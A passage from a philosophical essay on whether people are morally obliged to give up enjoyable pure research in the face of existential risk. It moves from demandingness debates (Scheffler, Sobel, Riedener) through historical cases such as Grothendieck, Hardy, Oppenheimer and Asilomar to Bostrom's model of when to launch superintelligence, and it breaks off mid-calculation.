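Wolf agrees that Mother Teresa was morally better than most people, but denies that it is always better to be morally better, because a life can also be good for its wit, skill or understanding. This is a convincing reason not to aim at sainthood, but a less convincing reply to Singer. He says that people who don't give are doing something wrong, and a person's wit or skill doesn't excuse leaving a child to drown in a pond.

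### Putting a number on the permission

Samuel Scheffler, whose thought experiment about the asteroid came up earlier, proposed a rule that allows for both personal projects and duties to others. His *agent-centred prerogative* lets a person give her own interests more weight than they would have in an impartial calculation. If she may multiply them by a factor *M*, she has a duty to make a sacrifice only when

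benefit to others > M × cost to herself

If *M* is 1, she must always do what is impartially best. If *M* is 1,000, she may keep something for herself unless giving it up would do others more than a thousand times as much good.

Suppose leaving mathematics for ten years would be as bad for her as losing a tenth of a life. In the earlier example, if each hour she works reduces the risk a hundredth as much as the average hour, ten years of her work cut the chance of extinction by one in 20 million. In expectation, that saves about 410 of the people now alive, which is 4,100 times her loss. She is free to stay in mathematics only if *M* is at least 4,100.

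The table gives the *M* she would need for larger futures and for a case where her hours do only a millionth as much as the average.

| Lives lost if humanity dies out | M needed if her hours do a hundredth of the average | M needed if they do a millionth |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion (people alive now) | 4,100 | Less than 1 |
| 50 billion (Thorstad's Simple Model, 20% risk per century) | 25,000 | 2.5 |
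| 10¹⁶ (Bostrom's future on Earth) | 5 billion | 500,000 |
| 10²⁴ (Greaves and MacAskill's largest estimate) | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹³ |

If *M* is less than 1, even an impartial morality would let her stay. In general, if her work reduces the chance of extinction by *p*, and extinction would cost *N* lives, she has a duty to switch whenever

pN > M × cost, or N > M × cost / p

So any fixed *M* fails once the future is large enough. If *M* is a million and her hours have a hundredth of the average effect, it fails at two trillion lives. Bostrom's future on Earth has 5,000 times as many.

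She could choose a higher *M*, but Mogensen (2020) points out in *Moral demands and the far future* that the same *M* applies when strangers are in ordinary danger. If *M* were 5 billion, she could let a thousand people die rather than run a one-in-a-million risk of death herself. Mogensen also considers an *M* above 10²⁰, a value she might need if humanity could settle the stars and run minds on computers. She would then have no duty to save billions of people, even if doing so carried a much smaller risk than driving to the supermarket.

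*High risk, low reward* points out that the problem is much less severe if humanity's future is probably short, since the duties are then mainly to people alive now. Thorstad thinks this should please consequentialists, who hold that the right act is always the one with the best results. Some people think it is flatly wrong to neglect today's poor for the sake of the far future, so consequentialism is easier to defend if it doesn't require this. But in the second row of the table, the *M* needed is still 25,000 if her work is moderately effective. Even if Thorstad is right about the future, Scheffler's rule protects her career only if she is allowed to value herself very highly or isn't very effective at the work.

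Another possibility, which Mogensen attributes to Derek Parfit, is that morality limits what present people must give up for future generations. If the limit is a tenth of a person's income, it stays a tenth however large the future population is. But a rigid limit would let someone who had already given a tenth refuse to give another pound, even if it was certain to save everyone. A better limit would rise when a person can clearly save many lives, but not just because a tiny chance multiplied by an enormous population is a large number. Whether this is defensible depends on the unsettled dispute about fanaticism.

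### Costs to people who get no help

Shelly Kagan raised a different objection to Scheffler's rule, which Sobel explains in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007). Permission to give her own interests extra weight lets a person cause harm as readily as allow it. If that weight, *M*, is 1,000, she could kill a rich uncle whenever the inheritance was worth more to her than a thousandth of his life. To rule this out, anyone who wants this permission also needs a separate rule against doing harm. She may then go to a concert instead of helping people, but she may not put them in danger.

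Sobel imagines that Sally will die unless she gets one of Joe's kidneys, and that Joe could live a decent but reduced life with the other. Most people feel that a moral theory is too demanding if it requires Joe to give up the kidney. Sally could reply that a theory that lets Joe keep it is even more demanding of her, since she loses her life. *Is Consequentialism More Demanding?* (2016), a blog post that sides with Sobel, says that so-called moderate views are "extremely costly for the worst-off".

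People who call only Joe's loss a demand must already believe that the losses a theory requires someone to bear matter more than the losses it permits others to suffer. Consequentialists deny this, so Sobel concludes that the demandingness objection can't be the basic reason for rejecting their theory. He leaves open whether there is another good reason. His argument does show that "this asks too much of me" isn't enough by itself. The number theorist needs to explain, as Williams tried to, why her evening or career is hers to use, and she should be able to give that explanation to someone who will die without her help.

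Mogensen thinks Sobel's reply works much less well when the help is for the far future. Actions that change the far future also change who is born. People who live in a worse future because we did too little would not have existed in the better one, so they have lost nothing as long as their lives are worth living. If humanity dies out, the people who are never born can't complain either. Meanwhile, people who are now very poor lose help under a theory that requires donors to concentrate on the far future. Mogensen had found Sobel's kind of reply particularly persuasive, so he is inclined to think utilitarianism is less plausible because the reply fails here.

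But extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time, and they could make the same complaint as Sally. Sobel's argument therefore still holds for the 8.2 billion people in the first row of the table, but it gives little support to demands based on the other rows.

### Caring less about the far future

The huge values of *M* come from counting each possible future person as heavily as someone alive now. Riedener argues in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* (2025) that people have good reason not to care equally about the two groups.

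Riedener rejects the idea that distance in time alone is the reason. If the universe froze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing, you would have just as much reason to buy your partner a present for the next day. He also denies that a lack of personal ties is a sufficient reason. People have no close ties to most strangers alive today, yet helping a quadrillion such strangers would still seem more important than almost anything else.

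Riedener's first argument concerns authenticity. He imagines Leah, a Zen teacher in Melbourne who finds meditation tedious and doesn't really believe the philosophy she teaches. Her life seems inauthentic because she acts on values she doesn't appreciate. Appreciating something in this sense requires caring about it because of the features that make it valuable. Riedener thinks people a million years from now will probably have friendships, arts and virtues that we can't imagine, and suggests that they might enjoy performances in which magnets move around them. If we can't know what will make their lives good, we can't care about it in the way we care about what makes our neighbours' lives good.

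His second argument is that helping such distant people adds much less meaning to our lives than helping people around us, because our influence on distant people is extremely indirect at best. He thinks we should often help our contemporaries even when work for the far future would be expected to do more good.

Both arguments assume that a good life includes things like friendship and achievement, not just pleasure or getting what one wants. The argument from authenticity is also weaker for basic harms, because we know quite well what agony is, even though we can't picture the art of the distant future. If authenticity only reduced the weight of each distant person by a fixed factor, a large enough future population would more than make up for the reduction. Counting each of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people as a millionth of a person would still leave the equivalent of ten billion people.

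The number theorist fears that extinction will come within a few decades. Riedener counts everyone who will live in roughly the next two hundred years as a contemporary, so his argument gives her no reason to care less about the people extinction would kill. He also says his view is compatible with doing much more for the far future than people do now.

### Emergencies and conscription

The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford defended utilitarianism by attributing its harsh demands to the state of the world. She argued that many people are always in desperate need, so the well-off face a constant emergency. If she is right, morality might leave people free to enjoy their own projects once nobody is desperately poor.

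Mogensen answers with an economic model in which everyone in each generation is equally well off. They can consume what they produce or invest it for later generations. If they want to maximize total well-being over time, the share of output they should save is approximately

s = (r − δ) / ηr

Here *r* is the return on investment, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and η measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. With a return of 4%, an extinction risk of 0.1% a year and η equal to 1, the members of this society should save 97.5% of everything they produce, even though they face no emergency. At the number theorist's risk of about 0.35% a year, they should still save 91%.

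Some economists reject the model because it leaves out technical progress that would make later generations richer anyway, and including it greatly lowers the best saving rate. Others prefer a higher η. If η is 2, the best saving rate falls from 97.5% to about 49%, but duties to the poor become more severe. Someone who consumes $36,000 a year would have to give up up to half of it to prevent a 1% loss to someone who consumes $360. The exact saving rate therefore means little, but the model shows that a duty to maximize well-being can be extreme even in a prosperous and equal world.

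Ordinary morality also requires large sacrifices in an emergency. When Britain went to war in 1939, the government began conscripting men aged 18 to 41, and many people who would find Singer's conclusion absurd think it was entitled to do so. A conscript could lose years of his career and might lose his life. This comparison, which Greaves and MacAskill also draw, makes it hard to argue that a number theorist could never be morally obliged to leave her subject for several years.

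But conscription differs from the argument for stopping in ways that matter to her. The government decided whom it needed and where, exempted people in many essential jobs, and conscripted millions of others too. People also expected the war to end. If existential risk is high for only ten years, leaving mathematics during that time would be like war service. If the danger lasts for centuries, the same demand would apply to every generation, and nobody would be free to go back to other work. *The Tyranny of Existential Risk* points out that a heroic sacrifice feels noble in the moment, but much less so when it means devoting a whole life to one cause.

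Even total war did not require people to put every hour to its best use. The pianist Myra Hess organised lunchtime concerts at the National Gallery in London throughout the Second World War, and people in uniform came to hear them. A duty to serve can take most of a person's working time and still leave her free to attend a concert.

### A fair share

Other people could help to prevent extinction too, so the number theorist may wonder why she should do more than her part. Singer considered this argument in 1971. If everyone in his circumstances gave £5, the refugees would have enough, so he might seem to owe only £5. He replied that he would owe only £5 if everyone else gave that much, but since they wouldn't, he could prevent more suffering by giving more.

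Liam Murphy thinks it unfair to make people do extra because others refuse. On his view, each person should sacrifice no more than she would have to if everyone did what they ought to from now on. L. Jonathan Cohen offered a more practical reason, that people will be tempted to give nothing if they know others will make up the difference.

A fair share of a limited task can be quite small. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost 0.14% of output, or about $140 a year for someone earning $100,000. At Jones's main estimate of 15.8%, the same person would pay $15,800 a year for ten years, which is a lot of money but doesn't take up her free time.

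Doing only one's fair share seems a reasonable limit when doing more would require a large sacrifice, but not when it would be easy. If two children are drowning and the only other adult walks away, someone who has rescued one child can't leave the other to drown just because she has done her half. So the number theorist may have to do somewhat more than her share when others do less, especially if few people have her skills. But it doesn't follow that she must keep making up for everyone else until she has no life of her own.

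Mogensen argues that fair shares do much less to limit demands based on the far future. In relieving poverty, each person's burden falls as more people help. But if future generations also do their duty and keep humanity safe, the future is likely to be longer and better, so protecting it now becomes more valuable. In his saving model, the demand to save 97.5% already assumes that every generation does its part.

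People alive now might also complain that earlier generations failed to do their share, for instance by leaving nuclear weapons behind. Mogensen replies that Murphy's and Cohen's arguments don't cover this case. Murphy's requires that the other people can still do their duty, and Cohen's that they could be tempted to give less, and neither is true of the dead. So fair shares limit what a person owes only if people can agree how large the whole task is, and anyone who counts every possible future life will want it to be enormous.

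### Whether fun needs a defence

People who say that the number theorist may enjoy her Friday evening could mean that fun is morally permitted, that it is as good as working to prevent an existential catastrophe, or that it needs no defence.

If fun is *permitted*, someone who goes to a concert does nothing wrong, even if she could have done more good elsewhere. Scheffler's prerogative, a limit on sacrifice and a fair-share rule would each allow this in some circumstances. None of them depends on how valuable music is, so she can admit that spending the hour on reducing existential risk would have been better for the world. The permission may have conditions, such as giving a tenth of her income or working on the problem for a few years.

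None of these arguments shows that fun does as much good as preventing catastrophe. To show that, someone would have to prove that their next hour of risk reduction would achieve very little, or that music is worth far more than people suppose. The first might be true for a particular person. But it is a mistake to conclude that a concert does as much good as risk reduction because going is morally permissible, and that mistake could lead a society to spend far too little on prevention.

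Wolf comes closest to saying that fun needs no defence. She thinks even insisting that people are permitted to live less than perfectly moral lives is misleading, because we are under no general requirement "that we apply for permission". Loving music is a good reason to listen to it, not an excuse for failing to do something else. This seems right about most evenings, since anyone who thinks they must justify every concert has in effect already accepted premise 5.

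On some evenings, it would be wrong for the number theorist to stay at the concert. Suppose a laboratory calls her during the interval because a dangerous virus may have escaped, and she is the only person who can quickly work out where it will spread. Her enjoyment of the Schubert would not justify going back to her seat.

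## When the research itself adds to the danger

Suppose the number theorist had helped to make the escaped virus, as well as being needed to trace it. For two years she had done mathematics for a laboratory that alters viruses to see which changes help them spread, and she found the work as absorbing as any conjecture. She could not have defended that work by comparing it to concerts, because it was one of the very few activities that make a catastrophe more likely as well as using up time.

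### Declining to help and putting people at risk

In an earlier example, ten years of the number theorist's work on risk reduction lowered the chance of extinction by one in 20 million, which saves about 410 lives in expectation. Suppose that ten years in the virus laboratory would raise the chance by the same amount. If only consequences count, turning down the first job is as bad as taking the second, because each choice leads to about 410 more expected deaths than its alternative.

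Most people think taking the virus job is far worse than turning down the safety job. Turning down the safety job leaves everyone else in the same danger as if she had never been born, while taking the virus job adds to that danger. Even if strangers have no claim on her working life, they surely have a claim not to be killed by her work.

This is why a permission to pursue one's own projects doesn't cover dangerous research. Scheffler's prerogative needed a separate rule against doing harm to protect the rich uncle, and that rule also protects strangers from a virus. Similarly, Williams's argument about integrity protects a life built around mathematics from other people's demands, but it doesn't entitle the mathematician to risk other people's lives.

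Consequentialists reject the distinction between harming and failing to help, but even for them, the comparison with the concert doesn't justify dangerous research. They condemn many concerts, as well as research whose expected harm exceeds its expected good.

Consent can make a risk acceptable. A mountaineer accepts the danger of falling, and the laboratory's staff accept some danger of infection. The people in the surrounding town haven't agreed to any risk, and if the virus could spread around the world, nobody could ask everyone it might reach. Requiring unanimous agreement would also give each of 8.2 billion people a veto over every risky activity. Instead, governments license dangerous work on their citizens' behalf. This is a reasonable substitute when the danger stays within the country, but one government's licence is weak authority for putting the other 190 or so countries at risk,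 and no government represents people who would never be born.

### The drive to the concert

A defender of the laboratory can reply that everything is risky. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every hundred million miles driven, so a ten-mile round trip to the concert has roughly a one-in-eight-million chance of killing somebody, possibly a cyclist with no interest in the music. If it is wrong to put strangers at any risk without asking them, the number theorist can't drive to the concert, and the proves-too-much objection applies again.

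This reply defeats a ban on imposing any risk at all, but it doesn't show that all risks are alike. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving more or less qualifies, though the system is less fair to cyclists than to motorists. Most people whom drivers endanger also drive, or at least eat food that came by road, and the law requires drivers to pass a test and carry insurance.

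The size of the possible harm matters too. An experiment with the same one-in-eight-million chance of killing everyone on Earth would cause about a thousand deaths in expectation, compared with a tiny fraction of one death for the drive. So even people who accept that probability when they drive shouldn't disregard it in a laboratory.

Some harms also can't be put right. A manufacturer can recall a car with faulty brakes, and the survivors can change the law, but nobody can recall a virus. Societies have mostly learned to manage technology by making mistakes and correcting them, which is possible only if some people survive the mistakes.

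It also matters who benefits. When an experiment mainly offers a scientist enjoyment and a good publication, she is putting everyone at risk for her own benefit. But if the work might lead to a vaccine, the people it endangers could benefit too, and stopping it could also lead to deaths.

These considerations don't give an exact threshold, but they don't count against ordinary mathematics. Suppose, for illustration, that the number theorist's conjecture has one chance in a million billion of helping to cause extinction. The expected loss of life is then about the same as from seventy drives to the concert. Anyone who wants her to stop because her work is dangerous has to show that it is much more dangerous than that.

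### Grothendieck stops

The great mathematician Alexander Grothendieck came to believe that all scientific research was dangerous, including his own. In the 1960s he rebuilt algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations, at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHÉS) near Paris. Jackson's *Comme Appelé du Néant—As If Summoned from the Void* quotes a colleague as saying that he worked on the foundations of the subject "seven days a week, twelve hours a day, for ten years".

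In 1967 Grothendieck spent three weeks in Vietnam, where an air raid killed two mathematics teachers. Two years later he learned that his institute, the IHÉS, took some of its money from the French military, though never more than about 5% of its budget. The permanent professors insisted that the director stop accepting it. The director agreed, but took a grant from the army minister a few months later when funds ran short. Grothendieck tried to persuade his colleagues to resign with him, but none did, not even Pierre Deligne, whom he had recommended for his post less than a year before. Grothendieck's letter of resignation is dated 25 May 1970.

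A month later he told a packed lecture hall at Orsay that, with humanity under threat, mathematical research was "harmful". That summer he founded a group called Survivre ("to survive") to campaign against military conflict and environmental destruction. He expected many mathematicians to join at their international congress in Nice, but recalled that only two or three did.

On 27 January 1972, Alexander Grothendieck gave a lecture at CERN, the European centre for particle physics, titled *Allons-nous continuer la recherche scientifique ?* (*Will we continue scientific research?*). He said he had asked scientists why they did research, and most found the question so strange that they refused to consider it. Among those who did answer, the most common reason was "parce que ça me fait bien plaisir" ("because it gives me pleasure"), and the next most common was that somebody paid them.

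Grothendieck admitted that pleasure had been his main motive for doing research. But he thought he had enjoyed it largely because everyone around him agreed that it was noble, without ever saying why. He said that if its only purpose were to please a handful of mathematicians, society would hesitate to pay for it, just as it hesitates to pay people to play marbles. He was also amazed to discover that most scientists didn't enjoy research. They felt forced to keep producing papers, and he blamed that pressure for much of the despair he had seen among mathematicians. He concluded that the brilliant enjoyed research to the detriment of everyone below them.

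He gave two different reasons for stopping. At first, humanity's survival had seemed so urgent that it was "a folly to waste forces" on pure research. This is the complaint about time, which would rule out concerts too. He had planned to spend several years learning biology, but he lost interest in research "from one day to the next" once he and his friends had started Survivre.

By 1972 he had a second reason, which was that science itself had created the danger. He argued that none of the great threats to survival would exist in their present form if science had stayed where it was in 1900. An army can use the same basic biology that produced the polio vaccine to make microbes that resist every antibiotic. In his experience, other people can always divert research to bad ends, and do so, whatever the scientist intends.

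A listener objected to Grothendieck that if we ask what mathematics is for, we must also ask what music is for. This is the proves-too-much objection, made half a century before the current argument about AI. Grothendieck answered that music needs little training to enjoy, and that his unborn child had danced in the womb to jazz, whereas perhaps five to twenty people in the world could follow his recent mathematics. That explains why the public might rather pay for music, but it is a poor answer to the objection. A much better answer would have been that mathematics, unlike music, has been used to build bombs.

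He rejected coercion, and said he would turn down the power to persuade everyone if a fairy offered it. He predicted that research of the existing kind would wither on its own, because industrial civilization would collapse within a generation or two and people who had to grow their own food would lose interest in cataloguing particles. They would do other kinds of research, in fields and gardens, and might return to mathematics once their needs were met. He thought that a different way of living might save them, and that more science would not.

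The collapse he expected within "ten, twenty or thirty years" didn't come. He asked to teach a course on the same question at the Collège de France, where he had a visiting post, but the professors voted it down by about thirty-five to nine. He went on teaching mathematics, mostly at Montpellier, until a few years before he retired in 1988. He went back to research now and then, and finished a 1,300-page manuscript in 1981.

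The comparison with music doesn't apply to Grothendieck's second reason, but that reason also rules out too much. If the possibility of misuse were enough to condemn a piece of research, nobody should have developed antibiotics. The listener who brought up music made nearly the same point when he asked how many people in the room owed their lives to science. Grothendieck replied that hundreds of thousands of Vietnamese had died because of it. Both were right, which suggests judging lines of research one at a time. When Grothendieck resigned over the army's money, he was objecting to something specific, and his resignation is easier to defend than the lecture.

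### Hardy's clear conscience

The English number theorist G. H. Hardy had taken the opposite view. In *A Mathematician's Apology*, Hardy (1940) divided mathematics into the "trivial" kind that engineers use and the "real" kind that he and his friends did. Trivial mathematics helped gunners and aircraft designers, but he wrote that "real mathematics has no effects on war". Nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, and he thought it very unlikely that anyone would for many years. He concluded that a real mathematician had a clear conscience, because his occupation was "harmless and innocent".

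Hardy was already wrong. Over Christmas 1938, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had used Einstein's relation between mass and energy to calculate how much energy a splitting uranium nucleus releases. In 1932, the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski had used the theory of permutations, a branch of pure mathematics, to work out the wiring of the German army's Enigma machine, though Hardy could not have known this because it was secret. Since the late 1970s, number theory has been the basis of widely used encryption methods, which protect armies' messages as well as patients' records.

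These examples show that it is hard to guarantee research will stay useless, but they don't show that Hardy did anything wrong. We blame people for dangers they knew about or should have known about, and a number theorist in 1940 had no way to foresee these uses. The uses were also not obviously bad, since breaking Enigma helped to defeat Hitler.

Hardy's defence also required him to give up any claim to usefulness, which he did willingly. He wrote that he had never done anything "useful", for good or ill, and that his mathematics must be justified as art or not at all. Mathematicians who follow Flexner and tell governments that curiosity eventually produces useful results can't also claim, as Hardy did, that their work is harmless, because if theorems eventually change the world, some will change it for the worse.

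He partly retreated in a note at the end of the book. After hearing from the philosopher C. D. Broad and the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, he accepted that science also helps governments organize whole populations for war and spread propaganda, and that it has many other good effects. He called his section on war "much too 'sentimental'" but didn't rewrite it.

### Technically sweet

Grothendieck's colleagues did research for pleasure, and Hardy called it the one great permanent happiness of his life. Enjoyment is an excellent reason to do harmless research, but when the research is dangerous, enjoying it gives a scientist a motive to believe that the danger is small.

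J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, made the best-known admission that research can add to the danger. In October 1949 he chaired a committee that advised the American government against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), the edited transcript of his 1954 security hearing, includes parts of the committee's report. Two members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wrote that a weapon of unlimited destructiveness was a danger to humanity, and that it was "wrong on fundamental ethical principles" to begin developing it. Oppenheimer testified that the members had opposed the bomb because they disliked such a weapon, not because they thought it impossible to build.

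In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design for the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer told the hearing that he could hardly imagine the committee's 1949 report having the same tone if the committee had known then what it knew by 1951. He said that when people see something "technically sweet", they "go ahead and do it", and argue about what to do with it only after the technical success.

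The bomb was as destructive in 1951 as in 1949, so if the committee had objected to the weapon itself, an elegant way of making it should not have changed anyone's mind. But a workable design also made it more likely that the Soviet Union would build one, and by 1954 Oppenheimer thought the United States probably could not have prevented that. So we can't tell how much of the change came from strategy and how much from delight in the design, though Oppenheimer himself mentioned that it was technically sweet. Waiting until after a technical success to argue about it is a terrible idea when the success can't be undone.

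The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes Geoffrey Hinton making a similar remark at a meeting of the Royal Society in London that year. Hinton didn't expect human-level AI before 2070 but thought that political systems would use it to terrorize people. When Nick Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but admitted that the real reason was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

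Neither remark proves that the work was wrong. Someone can enjoy a project that is also worth the risk, as many surgeons do. But a person who badly wants to carry on will look harder for flaws in the arguments against it than in the arguments for it. She could ask whether she would accept the same defence from a rival she disliked, or for work that bored her. Better still, she could let someone with nothing to gain decide. She doesn't need these precautions when choosing whether to go to a concert, because if she overrates it, she wastes only her own evening.

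### "Somebody else would have done it"

When Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (reported in Fortune, 2023).

For much of his career that was doubtful. He took up neural networks as a graduate student in 1972, when few researchers believed in them and few would have done the work in his place. By 2012, when he and two students built a famously successful image-recognition network, fast chips and large datasets had made it much more likely that another group would soon do the same.

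Even if somebody else would have made a dangerous discovery anyway, that usually reduces the harm the researcher does without removing it. Bostrom measured a discovery's value by how much sooner people have it, and the harm of a dangerous discovery can be measured the same way. If somebody else would have done the work three years later, the world has three fewer years to prepare. The same reasoning applies to credit. Hinton shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work, but if it would have happened without him, he deserves less credit for it as well as less guilt.

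The excuse also assumes that rivals ignore one another. Oppenheimer's committee thought that the Soviet atomic programme was largely imitating the American one, so an American hydrogen bomb might hasten a Soviet one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the wartime bomb project because he feared that Germany would build the weapon first. He left when he learned late in 1944 that Germany wasn't going to. Hardly any of his colleagues followed, though many had joined for the same reason.

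A researcher may say that someone else would have done the same work on the same day. Even if that is true, the excuse sounds wrong, as it does from a shopkeeper who sells poison to a known murderer because the shop next door would have sold it. Williams's story of Jim is different because Jim saves the other villagers by shooting one, while a researcher who only does what her replacement would have done saves nobody.

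Others say that their own share is too small to matter. The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred hungry villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans, and a hundred bandits who each steal one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a difference that any villager could notice, but together they take everyone's lunch. Small shares can also be larger than they look when the stakes are high. *Imagining Dystopias* (2025), by CNTR, a research centre at Brown University, reports that over a thousand people attended a conference on language models in Montreal. If a thousand researchers together raised the chance of extinction by one percentage point, each one's equal share would be 82,000 expected deaths.

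A researcher could answer that chances as small as one in 100,000 shouldn't count, which is a respectable position in the dispute over fanaticism. But then she can't defend her work by pointing to its small chance of curing a disease or saving the world.

The claim that it is better for careful people to do the work is harder to dismiss, because if it is true, their joining in makes everyone safer. It depends on whether they really are more careful, and whether their caution makes up for the extra speed that another competitor brings. Every laboratory can claim to be more careful than the others, and people are poor judges of their own carefulness. The claim is more believable from a group that has said in advance what would make it stop, and has stopped when that happened.

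### A researcher asks whether it is worth it

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, put the question to that Montreal conference in October 2025. He begins the written version, *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025), by disclosing that he would gain financially if language models succeeded. He believes, but isn't certain, that he would quit if he thought the harms outweighed the benefits.

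His list of harms starts with electricity bills near data centres and a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Then come malicious software that reads everything on a victim's computer to find material for blackmail, help for people who want to make biological weapons, and finally AI that kills everyone. He thinks the last is unlikely, but says that people who reject it should have scientific reasons. He also points out that companies justify their models by promising things like a doubled human lifespan. Anyone who finds the risks too far-fetched to consider should be just as suspicious of benefits that large.

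Carlini had given a similar talk to cryptographers two months earlier. Afterwards, one of them asked why he was trying to recruit them, since they hadn't made the problem and only wanted to work on their "nicely scoped math proofs". Carlini admits he has no great counterargument. But he told the language-model researchers in Montreal, "You made the problem, it's your job to fix it." They were imposing a risk, while the cryptographer, like the number theorist, was only failing to help.

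He estimated that about 80% of the conference's papers were on making language models better and, counting generously, 20% were on anything close to safety. He didn't want to be remembered like the scientists who worked on improving cigarettes in the 1950s. He now spends about half his time on risks he used to regard as science fiction. He also recommends writing down if-then commitments in advance. For example, he supports releasing models openly as long as they can't easily help someone make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon.

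"I don't know," he says of whether the models are worth it, adding that people in his field have a responsibility to come up with a better answer. His reply is honest, but uncomfortable to hear from somebody who is helping to build them. Researchers who don't know whether their work is worth the danger are exposing strangers to that danger while they find out. Stopping might harm strangers too, so uncertainty alone doesn't settle whether to continue. But it does mean that the people doing the work should have to justify it to somebody other than themselves.

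### Stopping one thing

Scientists have sometimes decided that a particular line of work was too dangerous, and stopped it without giving up science, let alone music.

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours into a bacterium related to one that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere not to give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and not to join bacterial DNA to DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses.

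As far as anyone knows, the pause held. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for more dangerous experiments, and not to do the riskiest ones. Governments turned these rules into official guidelines, then relaxed them as time passed without the feared accidents. Insulin made by the new methods was on sale by 1982. Asilomar is weaker as an example of consent, because the people who judged the risk were mainly those who wanted to run the experiments.

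The call not to create mirror bacteria goes further, since it has no planned end. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life mostly uses just one. Proteins are built almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Immune systems recognize invaders partly by molecular shape, so they might fail to detect it, as might the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists warned in the journal Science that such an organism could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world. They asked researchers not to make one and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

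Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist in Minnesota, gave up a project she had found fascinating. The group thought that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so no existing industry had to shut down. It also wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because they break down slowly in the body and could make good drugs.

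Since then, scientists have discussed how early to stop, including at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make it convenient to manufacture those drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Banning only the finished organism might come too late to be useful, but banning every step towards it could prohibit a good deal of harmless chemistry.

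In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technology, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and strong public support. The second condition is a form of consent from the people who would bear the risk. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100,000 others signed. The statement did not call for people to give up existing AI tools or stop using narrower systems to look for drugs.

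No prohibition followed, and the leading companies carried on. The outcome differed from the biologists' because Berg and Adamala were asking their colleagues to give up work that they were giving up themselves, in fields with few competitors and little money yet at stake. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the statement, and each could say that if his company stopped, somebody else would do the work.

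## Weighing the benefits of dangerous research against the chance of catastrophe

Suppose the heads of the AI companies all agreed to stop developing superintelligence, and nobody else took up the work. People would be safe from it, but they would also lose any good it could have done them, such as curing the diseases that will otherwise kill them. Stopping dangerous research at the virus laboratory would also mean giving up possible benefits, but most of the formal work on weighing this kind of loss concerns advanced AI.

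Developers can go ahead with a dangerous technology now, later or never. If they never go ahead, people avoid the danger but give up all the benefits. If they wait, researchers have time to make the technology safer, and the people who lose most are those who die before it arrives. Many arguments about AI compare only two of these options, and adding the third can change the conclusion.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

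In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who will probably die within months without an operation but might die during it. Critics often compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that someone who refuses to play can expect to live, whereas people who refuse to build superintelligence will die anyway, as about 170,000 people do every day.

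This is a surprising argument from the philosopher who proposed maxipok. He reaches it by adopting a person-affecting view for this paper, so the loss of later generations doesn't count. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether digital minds matter morally.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, and they live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises life expectancy as long as

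(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which gives x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

With the number theorist's one-in-ten risk of catastrophe, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 1,260. The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, that limit would fall from 97% to 33%, or to 67% if life afterwards was also twice as good.

The model shows only that, on its assumptions, a launch with less than a 97% chance of extinction increases life expectancy. When a reader took this to mean that a 97% chance of extinction is acceptable, Bostrom replied that saying so would be highly misleading. The paper says that its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

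Life expectancy is also a poor guide to such a gamble. At a risk of 97%, the average of 42 years comes from a 3% chance of living 1,400 years and a 97% chance of dying immediately. Hardly anyone with 40 good years ahead of them would accept those odds to gain two years on average.

### How long to wait

Bostrom then allows people to wait. He gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch, which matches the average of 40 years left, and supposes that safety researchers remove a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The launch date that gives the longest life expectancy is

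t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here *p* is the risk from launching today, *m₀* is the yearly chance of death before the launch (0.025), and *m₁* is the chance after a successful one (1/1,400). The speed at which the risk falls is *r*, which is about 0.105 if researchers remove 10% of it each year. When the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the answer is

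t = (1/0.1054) × ln(0.5 × 0.1304/0.0243) ≈ 9.4 years

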